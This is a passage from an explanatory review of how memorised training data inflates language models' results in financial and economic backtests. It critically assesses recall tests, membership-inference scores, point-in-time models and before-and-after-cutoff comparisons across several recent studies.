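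The argument therefore rules out the simple inference from a high score on a remembered period to forecasting skill. It leaves room for inferences that add evidence about memory. If an evaluator could show that the model used memory for at most 20% of the outcomes, the formula would give:

*s* ≥ (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 75%

Recall tests show only the least that a model remembers, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, because a different question might bring out more. If a test found that the model could recall half the outcomes, and the model used all of them, its accuracy on the rest could be at most 60%. A recall test can therefore cast doubt on a model's skill but cannot establish it. An upper limit on memory has to come from another source, such as what is known about the training data.

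Low scores are also ambiguous. A model may score poorly because it forecasts badly, or because it has memorized people's mistaken expectations from the time and repeats them.

### Tasks that hindsight changes

The problem affects only some uses of language models on old documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. If the answer would stay the same, they call the task future-invariant, and a model trained on later text can do it safely.

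| Task on an old document | Could hindsight change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Copy the revenue figure from a filing | No |
| Count the words or identify the language | No |
| Judge whether the tone is positive | Yes |
| List the main risks | Yes |
| Decide which companies are similar | Yes |
| Forecast the share price | Yes |

A model that has learned about the 2008 crisis may label a 2007 article about the housing market negative, even if the article sounded optimistic to readers that year. Even when a model is only listing the risks mentioned in a document, it has to decide what counts as a risk, and it may favour the ones that later caused trouble.

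Even when asked only to copy a company's revenue from a filing, a model might instead give a later corrected figure that it remembers. The evaluator can check a copied number against the filing, but has no such check for tone. Evaluators can therefore reduce memory leakage by having the model only extract figures and using a fixed rule to make the trades, although the backtest then measures the rule and provides little evidence about the model's judgement.

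Sarkar and Vafa had already shown in 2024 that hindsight can leak into a model's risk predictions. Their Zoom example came from a test in which Llama 2 70B read the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and predicted each company's risks for 2020. It named COVID-19 in 12.2% of its answers, and still did so in 6.8% when the prompt told it to consider only information up to the call.

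They also looked for less obvious traces by running the test on calls from autumn 2018. The model mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 2.2% of its answers about 2019 and 8.0% of those about 2020. When they added supply chains to the search, the shares were 19.7% and 26.6%. A single answer that mentioned supply chains would not look suspicious. Some of the increase could also reflect real concerns in 2019, such as trade disputes.

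In a second test, Sarkar and Vafa gave the model short biographies of the two leading candidates in elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022 and asked who was more likely to win. The model was right 70% to 80% of the time even in very close races, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable. Sarkar and Vafa attribute this accuracy to training data. But if any biographies contained edits made after the election, some of the accuracy could have come from the prompt.

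### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) state in *Large Language Models* that a model's average error on a sample is a fair estimate of its error on the wider set of texts the researcher cares about only if the sample is no more likely than other texts to overlap with the training data.

For each text, define its training status as whether the training data contained it, and let:

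*w* = probability of that status, given that the researcher selected the text / probability of that status overall

If selection reveals nothing about training status, *w* is 1. The condition called no training leakage requires the expected sum of (*w* − 1) × error over the selected texts to be zero.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 headlines, half of them in a model's training data. The model predicts the share price correctly for 80% of those headlines and 50% of the others, or 65% overall. A researcher who happens to select only headlines from the training data gets 80%, which is too high for the whole collection. A random sample gives about 65% and meets the condition.

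Random sampling still does not fix backtests, because the 65% applies to that collection, which includes headlines the model remembers. An investor wants to know how the model will do on next year's headlines, none of which it has seen, and the figure for those is 50%. For this purpose, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a model with fixed, published weights and testing it on a sample of documents that appeared after those weights were published.

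To test whether GPT-4o had seen financial headlines from 2019 in training, researchers gave it the first half of each of 10,000 headlines. It completed 60 exactly, and 73 when the prompt included a date restriction. Exact completion is a strict test, so the model may have seen many more, although it could also have guessed the endings of a few formulaic headlines.

They ran the same test on 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and GPT-4o completed 344 exactly. It also predicted with 91.2% accuracy whether a bill would pass the House, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 92.6%. The exact completions are therefore far better evidence of memory than the accuracy.

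Ludwig and colleagues also consider the condition met for confidential documents that never entered any public collection. This is not enough for a backtest, because a model that was never trained on a private 2019 memo about Zoom may still have been trained on accounts of what happened to the company in 2020. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that the test is compromised if the training data included the outcome, even if they did not include the document.

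## How can memory be told apart from forecasting skill?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues proved that when a model remembers the outcomes, its score does not show how much of its performance is skill, so researchers need separate evidence about memory. One way to get it is to ask the model for each outcome without giving it anything to forecast from, then check whether its forecasts are better in the cases it recalls.

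### Comparing forecasts with recall

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asks a model two separate questions about each case. Its example is the camera company Kodak, whose shares tripled on 28 July 2020 on news of a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, then rose another 318% the next day.

The forecast question is whether the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", shown with its date, is good, bad or neutral news for the share price in the short term. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, answered "good". A "good" answer counts as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "bad" as −1.

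The recall question leaves out the headline and gives only the company and the date of the outcome. It asks whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on 29 July 2020, and allows the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". A program then reads the probability that the model assigned to each word. For Kodak, "up" had a probability of about 0.9999. The strength of recall is:

recall = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

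A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer, which may still be wrong.

The Kodak case proves little by itself, because someone who didn't know what happened on 29 July could also have called the headline good news. Gao and colleagues therefore asked the model both questions about each of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, covering 1,587 American companies.

The first check was whether the recall answers contained any information about the outcomes. In the half of cases with stronger recall, when the model answered "up" with certainty, the next-day return was on average 0.31 percentage points higher than when its answer leaned neither way. In the other half, there was no clear relation. That difference is small, since half of all returns in the sample were gains or losses of more than about 1%, so many of the model's confident answers were probably guesses.

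The main test is a regression, which estimates how returns vary with the forecast and with recall:

return = *β*₁ × forecast + *β*₂ × recall + *β*₃ × (forecast × recall) + error

*β*₁ is the extra return that follows "good" rather than "neutral" when the model recalls nothing. *β*₃, the coefficient on the interaction term, measures how much that extra return grows as recall rises from 0 to 1. If the model forecasts from the headline alone, its forecasts should be no better for outcomes it recalls, and *β*₃ should be zero. A positive *β*₃ suggests memory is improving the forecasts.

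Gao and colleagues estimated *β*₁ at 0.141 and *β*₃ at 0.162, after removing the average return of each company and each day. A forecast of "good" therefore went with the following extra return:

- with no recall: 0.141 percentage points
- with full recall: 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 percentage points

The estimate of *β*₃ was 3.6 times its standard error. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant when this ratio, the *t*-statistic, is above about 2. Memory might only have made the model more confident, but *β*₃ hardly changed when the model's confidence in each forecast was added to the regression.

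The test was repeated on company investment. The model read the start of an earnings call and predicted, on a scale from −1 to +1, whether the company would cut or raise its spending on buildings and equipment. Across 106,994 calls from 2006 to 2020, with no recall, a forecast one point higher went with investment two quarters later that was higher by 0.53% of the company's assets. With full recall, the difference was 1.05%. This result is less secure because the *t*-statistic was 2.01 and the model answered "unknown" so often that average recall was only 0.028.

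### What the interaction term can miss

Gao and colleagues checked this by running the test on 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. Recall fell almost to zero and the interaction was no longer significant, which they take as confirmation that the earlier interaction came from memory. But if recall is close to zero in every case, the regression has almost no variation from which to estimate *β*₃, so the interaction would probably not have been significant whether or not the earlier one came from memory.

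The forecasts did better in 2024 than in 2012 to 2023. Without the recall terms, a one-step higher forecast went with an extra return of 0.436 points in 2024, compared with 0.209 in the earlier period. If memory had supplied most of the earlier accuracy, we would expect the 2024 figure to be lower. Memory may still have contributed, because the two periods differ in other ways, but the increase shows that the link between forecasts and returns can change a lot for reasons other than memory.

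Recall was very uneven over time, which matters for the main result. In slides on the test, Gao and colleagues report average recall of 0.88 for 2020, 0.18 for 2022 and 0.016 for 2023, although the model's stated cutoff was the end of 2023. If headlines moved share prices more during the pandemic, the forecasts would look better in the year with the strongest recall, even if recall played no part. Removing each day's average return does not solve this, because it doesn't change how strongly returns are linked to news. Letting the effect of the forecast vary by year would help.

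The test can also fail to find leakage that exists. In the notation of Sarkar and Vafa, *μ* is the best forecast from the information available and *ε* is the surprise. Gao and colleagues assume that a contaminated forecast has the form:

forecast = *μ* + *γ* × recall × *ε*

Here *γ* is the share of the remembered surprise that enters the forecast. Suppose that the variance of the surprises is nine times that of *μ*. For outcomes that the model fully recalls, their formula then gives the change in the outcome that goes with a one-point higher forecast:

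| Share of the surprise that enters the forecast (*γ*) | Change in outcome per point of forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The figure is always 1.00 for outcomes that the model does not recall. A model that copies the remembered outcome exactly would therefore look the same in this comparison as one that uses no memory. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, and such perfect forecasts would arouse suspicion in practice. However, *β*₃ is also a poor measure of how much leaks, since a share of 0.2 has a larger effect in the table than a share of 0.5.

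The proof also assumes that surprises are equally variable whether or not the model recalls them. Kodak fits this assumption poorly, since the size of its rise on 29 July is what attracted so much coverage.

### Was the text in the training data?

The first version of the paper, drafted in December 2025, measured how familiar the headline or transcript was to the model and had no recall question. It used membership inference, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data.

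As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the tokens before it. A text that the model saw in training should contain few tokens that it finds very unlikely. The score that Gao and colleagues chose, Min-K%, therefore uses only the least likely 20% of tokens. In a headline of ten tokens, that means two. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, the score is their geometric mean:

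√(0.02 × 0.005) = 0.01

A higher score is supposed to mean that the text was more likely in the training data.

Both versions of the test gave similar results. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity strengthened the effect of the forecast by 37% for share returns and 19% for investment. With the recall question, the figures were 32% and 12%. The recall question asks about the outcome directly, whereas familiarity with a headline is only indirect evidence that the model knows what the shares did next. A headline in a common style can also seem familiar without having been in the training data.

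Researchers usually judge membership scores by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Suppose two texts from the training data score 0.8 and 0.6, and two from outside it score 0.7 and 0.3. The training text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

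*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five membership scores on prompts dated from January 2019 to June 2024 about 50 large American companies.

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Loss | Average improbability of all the tokens |
| Min-K% | Average for the least likely 20% of tokens |
| Min-K%++ | The same, adjusted for how the model spread its probabilities at each point in the text |
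| Zlib ratio | Loss, relative to how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text |
| Reference ratio | Loss, relative to the loss of another model |

Roy and colleagues scored each prompt with seven models that had different training cutoffs, and tested whether the scores could identify the models trained on data from the prompt's date. The scores seemed to work at first, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.99. But some models assign higher probabilities to almost any text than others do, and those models also tended to have later cutoffs. The original scores mostly reflected these differences between models. When the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUCs fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

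One small model, TinyLlama, seemed to be an exception, with an AUC of 0.93 for prompts from before and after its cutoff. Roy and colleagues then compared only prompts dated near the cutoff, which differ little except in whether the training data could have covered them. The AUC fell to 0.43 within six months of the cutoff and 0.38 within three months. The AUC of 0.93 for the whole period therefore seems to reflect gradual changes in the prompts over five years.

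A combined score also perfectly separated prompts inside the model's training period from those outside it. This result followed from how the groups were defined, because the score included the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff, and the same two dates determined each prompt's group.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that filtering out suspect forecasts produced a Sharpe ratio of 4.11. Roy and colleagues have withdrawn that claim because they had charged trading costs only to the competing strategies and had treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days. After the corrections, the best version of the filter had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, slightly below the 0.38 achieved by leaving out the weakest of the seven models, with no attempt to detect memory.

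Despite these results, membership scores might still detect an exact copy of a training text. Roy and colleagues used templates such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at", which may never have appeared in the training data in that form, and they tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. But a backtest's evaluator needs to know whether the model learned the outcome in any wording, and the scores gave no usable evidence of that.

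### Why chance is the wrong baseline

A recall question also needs a baseline, because a model can do better than guessing without remembering anything. The investment data of Gao and colleagues suggests this. For quarters after the stated cutoff, which the model could not have remembered, the recall probabilities were tiny, but the difference between the probabilities of "up" and "down" still predicted how much companies invested, with a *t*-statistic of 2.98. The model may have leaned towards "up" for the kinds of companies that usually invest heavily.

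Arunkumar and colleagues addressed this by putting the same questions to models whose training text could not contain the answers. They used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text from before the end of its year. For each question, the memory-free baseline is the version whose training text ends before the year the outcome became known. A later section describes how researchers build such point-in-time models.

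In the main question, a model was given only a calendar quarter and had to say whether the first official estimate of American GDP growth for that quarter was above or below 2%. The question covered all 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The AUC here is the probability that the model leaned more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter whose estimate was above 2% than for a randomly chosen quarter whose estimate was below it.

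| Model | AUC, 2000–2024 | AUC, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, always a version from before the outcome | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to 2011 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to 2024 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.77 |

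The version of ChronoGPT trained to 2011 scored 0.64 overall. Some of that could be memory, since its training data may have included text about growth before 2012, but it scored 0.60 on the later quarters, which the data could not have covered. The versions trained to 2015 and 2019 scored 0.66 and 0.70 on outcomes published after their training ended, although these scores are based on only 37 and 21 quarters.

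Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to the models' biases about dates and periods. For example, a model may favour "above" for every quarter of a decade for no good reason. If growth in that decade happened to be strong, the model would score above 0.5, and an evaluator who used 0.5 as the baseline would wrongly conclude that it had memorised the figures.

The problem was worse when Arunkumar and colleagues asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. DatedGPT, another family of point-in-time models, scored 0.79 on 31 decisions it could not have known about. The modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95, but Arunkumar and colleagues draw no conclusion from these scores because they do not know what the memory-free models were using to answer.

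On the GDP question, six of the seven modern models did significantly better than the ChronoGPT baseline, after a correction for the seven comparisons. This is good evidence that they have memorized something about past growth. They seem to have memorized which years were strong or weak, since the modern models did little better than chance at telling apart quarters of the same year. However, few years contained both strong and weak quarters, so the test could easily have missed memory of individual quarters.

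The choice of memory-free model also affects the conclusion. Arunkumar and colleagues used a baseline that scored 0.48, which is easy to beat. The version trained on data up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the later quarters, so it is a harder baseline there. Six of the modern models still beat it by 0.08 to 0.17, but the smallest scored below it. Arunkumar and colleagues do not report whether these differences are statistically significant.

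The results also did not show that large models remember more than small ones. Like the seven modern models, the ChronoGPT version trained to 2024, with about 1.55 billion parameters, could have read about every outcome. The modern models all scored higher than it did, by 0.02 to 0.19, but none of the differences was significant after the correction. A comparison within single versions of the point-in-time models was also inconclusive, because their AUCs were not reliably higher for outcomes they could have seen than for later ones.

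Arunkumar and colleagues also tested membership scores on one model, OLMo-2, whose main training collection is open to search. They searched it for 14-word passages from the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes, and found matches for 68% of the documents published up to 2021 and for none published since 2023. The newest document with a match was from 2 November 2022, although the developer gives the model's cutoff as December 2023.

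This allowed a direct check of Min-K%. The collection contained nearly all of the short policy statements but far fewer of the long minutes, and the Min-K% score separated the two types of document well (AUC 0.83). Among documents of the same type from the same year, however, it hardly separated those in the collection from the rest (AUC 0.54, consistent with chance). Comparing all the documents at once would have produced a much higher AUC, which a researcher could have mistaken for evidence of membership.

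### Does the memory improve the forecast?

The GDP question shows that a model could use the past growth figures it remembers. To test whether it does, Arunkumar and colleagues built a statistical forecast of current-quarter growth from the vintages of eleven economic series available at the time. They then added a language model's reading of the latest Federal Reserve document, such as whether the document described the risk of inflation as high or low.

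If memory helps, readings from a modern model should reduce the forecast error more than readings from the memory-free one. In 150 monthly forecasts from 2012 to 2024, the error with the modern model's readings ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with the memory-free model's. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This does not show that memory had no effect, because the test could detect only large effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the error fell by at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. The 150 forecasts cover only 50 quarters, and the economic swings of 2020 and 2021 dominate the results. Forecasts using any modern model's readings were less accurate than those using the memory-free readings when 2021 was excluded, but at least as accurate when 2020 was excluded.

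The forecast that the readings were supposed to improve was also poor, since even without any text it was slightly less accurate than the average of past growth. A similar forecast of inflation worked much better, but again no benefit from memory remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses forecast accuracy to look for leakage should report the smallest effect the test could have detected.

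### A test that does not need the weights

Commercial models may return only text, so membership scores and the probabilities used in Gao and colleagues' test are often unavailable. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measures memory and its effect on decisions from the text alone. It gives a model American economic data for one month between 2005 and 2026, as the data stood at that time, and asks for eight trading ideas, each with a direction. Four versions of the prompt differ in what they reveal about the date.

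| Version | Clues to the date in the background information | Date shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Kept | True date |
| Date only | Removed | True date |
| Masked | Removed | None |
| Wrong date | Not the subject of the comparison | Shifted by 66 months |

Jia counts how often the ideas are bearish, meaning that they expect a fall, in 11 months of crisis and 36 calm months. In the masked version, one setup of the Chinese model Qwen3.6 27B was bearish slightly less often in the crisis months, by 3.5 percentage points. Adding the date alone made it bearish 15.8 points more often in those months. The effect of the date is therefore:

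15.8 − (−3.5) = 19.3 percentage points

The economic data were the same in both versions, so the change must have come from what the model associates with the date. When the model is given a wrong date, its pessimism can follow that date even if the data do not fit it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false date than by the true one.

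Jia found significant effects of this kind in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which the test gave a usable result. A full test of a mid-priced model cost $19 to $30.

Telling a model the date can strongly affect its answers without look-ahead leakage. A model told that it is October 2008 may become pessimistic because it knows that banks were failing. Investors knew this at the time, but the masked data left it out. Jia therefore describes the effect as knowledge of the period, which does not have to include the outcome.

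HindsightBench also tests recall by giving a model only a date and asking for the outcome 20 times. It uses the share of definite answers in place of a probability. Three small models gave definite answers for every period but were right only 43% to 50% of the time, so Jia treats their answers as guesses. For the other 12 models, the measured knowledge boundary is the last month for which more than a tenth of attempts produced a definite answer. These boundaries ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the models had a published cutoff, and for five of them the boundary was three to eight months before it.

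The results depend on how precisely the model's weights are stored. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save computing power, and the 19.3-point effect came from such a version of Qwen3.6 27B. With more precise weights, the effect was 5.6 points, which could be chance. An evaluator should therefore test for memory on the exact version used in the backtest.

### Why recall and forecasts can disagree

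Two of Jia's models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B, gave definite answers about outcomes up to a clear point in time, but adding the date to the prompt had no reliable effect on their trading ideas. As with GPT-4o's forecasts of closing prices, the prompt may not have brought out what the models remember. The memory may also add nothing useful, since a model that remembers 2021 as a year of strong growth gains little if the economic data in the prompt already show it.

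The opposite case, in which a model fails the recall question but still uses later information, is harder to detect. A model can answer "unknown" because its developer trained it to be cautious, or because it cannot assess what it has learned, the problem Qian and colleagues examined. The question may also be too narrow. A model might not recall whether Kodak rose on 29 July 2020 but still have learned that shares linked to COVID-19 treatments rose sharply that summer, which would be enough to improve its trades.

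Searching the training data avoids relying on the model's answers, but developers rarely make the data public. Even in an open collection like OLMo-2's, a search for exact passages can miss an outcome that the training text describes in other words.

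## How much does leakage inflate results, and do published studies rule it out?

Recall tests show what a model has memorized about past markets, but not how much this adds to a reported return. To estimate that, researchers usually run the same trading agent on dates before and after its model's stated training cutoff and measure how far the results fall.

### Five agents before and after the cutoff

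In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on five published agents: FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, and traded shares of large companies in the NASDAQ-100 index. The earlier test period ran from April to September 2021 and the later one from July to December 2024. Li and colleagues chose these periods because the market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.79% and 13.35%.

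Every agent did much worse in 2024. Total returns fell by between 50.18% (TradingAgents) and 71.85% (FinMem). Sharpe ratios fell by between 51.48% (QuantAgent) and 62.23% (FinCon), and TradingAgents' fell by 55.68%.

These figures are percentages of each agent's own earlier result, so they don't show how much alpha was left. Suppose an agent's return fell by half, from 40% to 20%. Its alpha over the market would have fallen from 26.2 to 6.7 percentage points, or by about three-quarters. If its return had instead fallen from 28% to 14%, almost all of its alpha would have disappeared.

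Li and colleagues write that the return "collapses to a statistical zero" after the cutoff. This overstates their results, since TradingAgents kept about half of its earlier return. They also ran a second test from July 2024 to June 2025, a period GPT-4o could not have memorized, and TradingAgents earned more than a buy-and-hold investor on all six assets. For example, it returned 59.28% on Nvidia shares, compared with 27.81% for holding them. However, one year and six well-known assets are too few to show skill.

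The 2021 results may also have benefited from input leakage. Li and colleagues do not give the date of the NASDAQ-100 membership list they used. A recent list would probably raise returns more in 2021 than later, because the listed companies had more of their growth still ahead of them. Some of the fall in returns would then come from the list of companies rather than the model's memory.

### Decisions that stay the same when the data change

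Li and colleagues also ran the agents once on true data and once on altered data for ten large companies, at 30 moments each between January 2022 and June 2023. In one case, they lowered Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from $8.29 billion to $7.64 billion, described it as below expectations, and left the share prices alone. They interpret an unchanged decision as a sign that the agent is relying on a remembered outcome.

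FinMem made the same decision in 82% of cases, QuantAgent in 78%, FinAgent in 72%, FinCon in 71% and TradingAgents in 69%.

An agent may stick with its decision for reasons other than memory. One that always buys would score 100% without remembering anything, and one that relies mainly on prices would ignore altered news. Some of the changes also gave an agent little reason to reconsider. For Tesla in October 2022, Li and colleagues wanted to replace a rising price with a falling one, but the true price was almost flat, moving from $221.72 to $222.04. They also changed an indicator of recent price moves from "oversold" to "neutral", but another indicator stayed "bearish".

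All the dates in this test come before GPT-4o's cutoff, so we do not know how often the agents would keep their decisions without an outcome to remember. If they also kept 70% to 80% of their decisions on altered data from 2024, memory would not be the explanation. It would also help to check whether the unchanged decisions were unusually accurate about what the shares really did next.

GPT-4o could answer many questions about this period. Li and colleagues tested it and two other models on 2,000 questions about market events from the same 18 months, and average scores for the four types of question ranged from 85% to 93%. But the marking was generous. GPT-4o received full marks for naming Walmart as the best performer in the S&P 500 on 16 June 2022, when the correct answer was the mining company Newmont.

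Low consistency is not necessarily a good sign either. In Li and colleagues' FactFin system, a language model writes trading rules as code, and the system favours rules whose decisions change when the data change. Its consistency was 24% to 34%, depending on the asset, while an agent choosing at random among buy, sell and hold would score about 33%.

### Comparing the fall with strategies that have no memory

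Benhenda made a similar before-and-after comparison in *Look-Ahead-Bench* but also included conventional trading rules, which have no memorised market history to draw on. The language models ran inside AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program in which several agents analyse each company and another sets the portfolio's weights at the start of each month. The portfolio could hold only Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla.

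The test also included Pitinf, three commercial point-in-time models from PiT-Inference with a stated cutoff of January 2020. The table gives alpha, in percentage points, over buying and holding the five shares, which returned 25.32% in the first period and 24.75% in the second.

| Strategy or model | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum: buy recent winners | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
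| Equal weights, restored monthly | +0.36 | −2.42 | −2.78 |
| Mean reversion: buy recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Random trading | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.44 | +3.29 | +0.85 |
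| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |

The three ordinary language models lost 15 to 22 points of alpha, while the point-in-time models hardly changed. Benhenda concludes that the ordinary models had benefited from look-ahead bias in 2021.

But returns from random trading and mean reversion also fell by more than 10 points, and the moving-average rule's return rose by almost 10, so changes of this size can occur without any memory. The random strategy bet on rises and falls equally often, so its expected return was close to zero in both periods. It returned 11.43% in 2021 and 0.56% in 2024, a difference that must be mostly luck. The ordinary models' returns still fell by about 4 to 11 points more than any conventional strategy's.

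The sample is also very small. Each model chose a portfolio from five shares once a month, making only six portfolios per period, and Benhenda reports a single return for each. A large bet on Nvidia or Tesla in one good month could account for much of a model's alpha. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends testing at least 20 to 30 shares over four or more periods.

The point-in-time models' stable results don't necessarily show forecasting skill. Pitinf-Small returned 25.07% and 24.81% in the two periods, almost the same as buy-and-hold. A model that held all five shares without forecasting anything would also have been stable, with an alpha near zero in both periods. Pitinf-Large is more interesting because it beat buy-and-hold by at least six points each time, but momentum did about as well on average.

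Benhenda also argues that ordinary models trade worse on new data as they get larger, because they have memorized the old data more strongly. The results for the two Llama models contradict this, since the larger one did better in 2024 and lost less alpha. The argument therefore depends on DeepSeek, which differs from the Llama models in much more than size.

Benhenda gives DeepSeek's cutoff as July 2024, the first month of the period that is supposed to be new to the model. If DeepSeek remembered some of that period, memory may have helped it there too, and the fall in performance would understate the effect of leakage. The next section covers an attempt to measure where the model's knowledge ends.

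The paper's listing in the economics database EconPapers gives Benhenda's affiliation as a mathematics laboratory in Paris, not PiT-Inference. Such a listing would not show whether Benhenda has some other stake in the commercial models that did well.

### Inflation forecasts collected in real time

In *ChatMacro*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts made for simulated past dates with forecasts made before the outcomes existed. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had no internet access, to forecast American consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next 12. In October 2025, they gave it nearly the same prompt for every day from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it to treat that day as the present and to use no later information.

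They compared its forecasts for the current month with daily estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which come from a statistical model and serve as a control. If inflation became harder to predict, the Cleveland Fed's errors should have grown too.

OpenAI has given two cutoffs for GPT-4 Turbo, April 2023 and December 2023. Alam and colleagues use the earlier one.

| | Simulated, January 2019 to April 2023 | Simulated, May 2023 to April 2024 | Real time, May 2024 to June 2025 |
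|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio of the two errors | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Wrong direction of change, GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Wrong direction of change, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was lowest in real time, but inflation had become much steadier by then, which made it easier to predict. Comparing the model with the Cleveland Fed controls for this change. The model's error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's before the cutoff and 7.3 times in real time, so Alam and colleagues conclude that the simulated tests greatly overstate its ability.

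That conclusion depends partly on using a ratio. If we subtract the Cleveland Fed's error instead, the gap is 0.119 before the cutoff and 0.069 in real time, so GPT-4 Turbo looks better in real time than before the cutoff. Whether the estimates moved in the right direction is more convincing evidence because it depends less on how much inflation moves. After the cutoff, the model's estimates moved the wrong way in more than half the months, while the Cleveland Fed's remained mostly right. But the two later periods cover only 26 months.

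The forecasts in the middle column were also simulated, but they cover months after the April 2023 cutoff. Relative to the Cleveland Fed's forecasts, they were at least as poor as the real-time ones. The advantage therefore seems to come from dates covered by the training data, not from the simulated setting.

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from one set of longer forecasts. When the model was told that it was May 2021 and asked to forecast inflation for May 2022, it answered 8.6% in 17.5% of cases. The actual figure was 8.53%, but inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. A forecaster in May 2021 would have been very unlikely to predict 8.6%, as with the pandemic in Sarkar and Vafa's Zoom example.

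### What a fall after the cutoff can include

After its training cutoff, GPT-4 Turbo also lacked recent data that a forecaster could legitimately use. An economist estimating inflation for March 2025 would know February's figure or at least January's, but the model had no recent figures in its training data or its prompt. Even a model with no look-ahead leakage would forecast badly without them. Alam and colleagues added the top ten results of a Bing search to the prompt, but the forecasts then varied more and were not consistently more accurate.

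The difference between results before and after a cutoff therefore has at least four parts:

fall in score = lost memory of outcomes + lost background knowledge + changed markets + luck

Only the first is look-ahead leakage. Choosing two periods with similar market returns, as Li and colleagues and Benhenda did, does not remove the others. A market can rise by 13% because most shares rise a little or because a few rise a lot, and a strategy may do well in one case and badly in the other.

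A small fall in performance doesn't rule out leakage either. If the later market happened to suit an agent better, that could offset the performance it lost by no longer remembering outcomes. In Gao and colleagues' study, for instance, the model's forecasts from headlines were more closely related to returns in 2024 than in earlier years, although its recall had almost disappeared.

Testing two models with different cutoffs on the same dates can help separate the effect of memory from that of market conditions. An easy market should help both models, but only the one with the later cutoff can have the outcomes in its training data. We can make a rough version of this comparison from Benhenda's results by pairing each ordinary model with the point-in-time model closest to it in size. The figures are the ordinary model's alpha minus the point-in-time model's, in percentage points.

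| Pair | 2021: only the ordinary model could remember | 2024: little or no memory in either | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Pitinf-Small | +14.06 | −3.48 | −17.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Pitinf-Medium | +16.83 | +0.73 | −16.10 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 and Pitinf-Large | +14.71 | −8.36 | −23.07 |

The middle pair fits the memory explanation best. Llama 3.1 70B and Pitinf-Medium performed almost equally in 2024, but Llama was 17 points ahead in 2021, when only Llama's training data could have included the outcomes.

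This comparison is far from conclusive because the paired models differ in more than their cutoffs and each result comes from one run. Also, if a point-in-time model mostly held the five shares, subtracting its alpha would do little to correct for market conditions, so a good control has to trade about as actively as the model being tested.

Models from a single training series would make a fairer comparison. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, with a version saved for each month from 2013 to 2024. An evaluator could test the June and December 2021 versions on decisions from the second half of that year. Many of the outcomes would appear in the December version's training data but not in the June version's.

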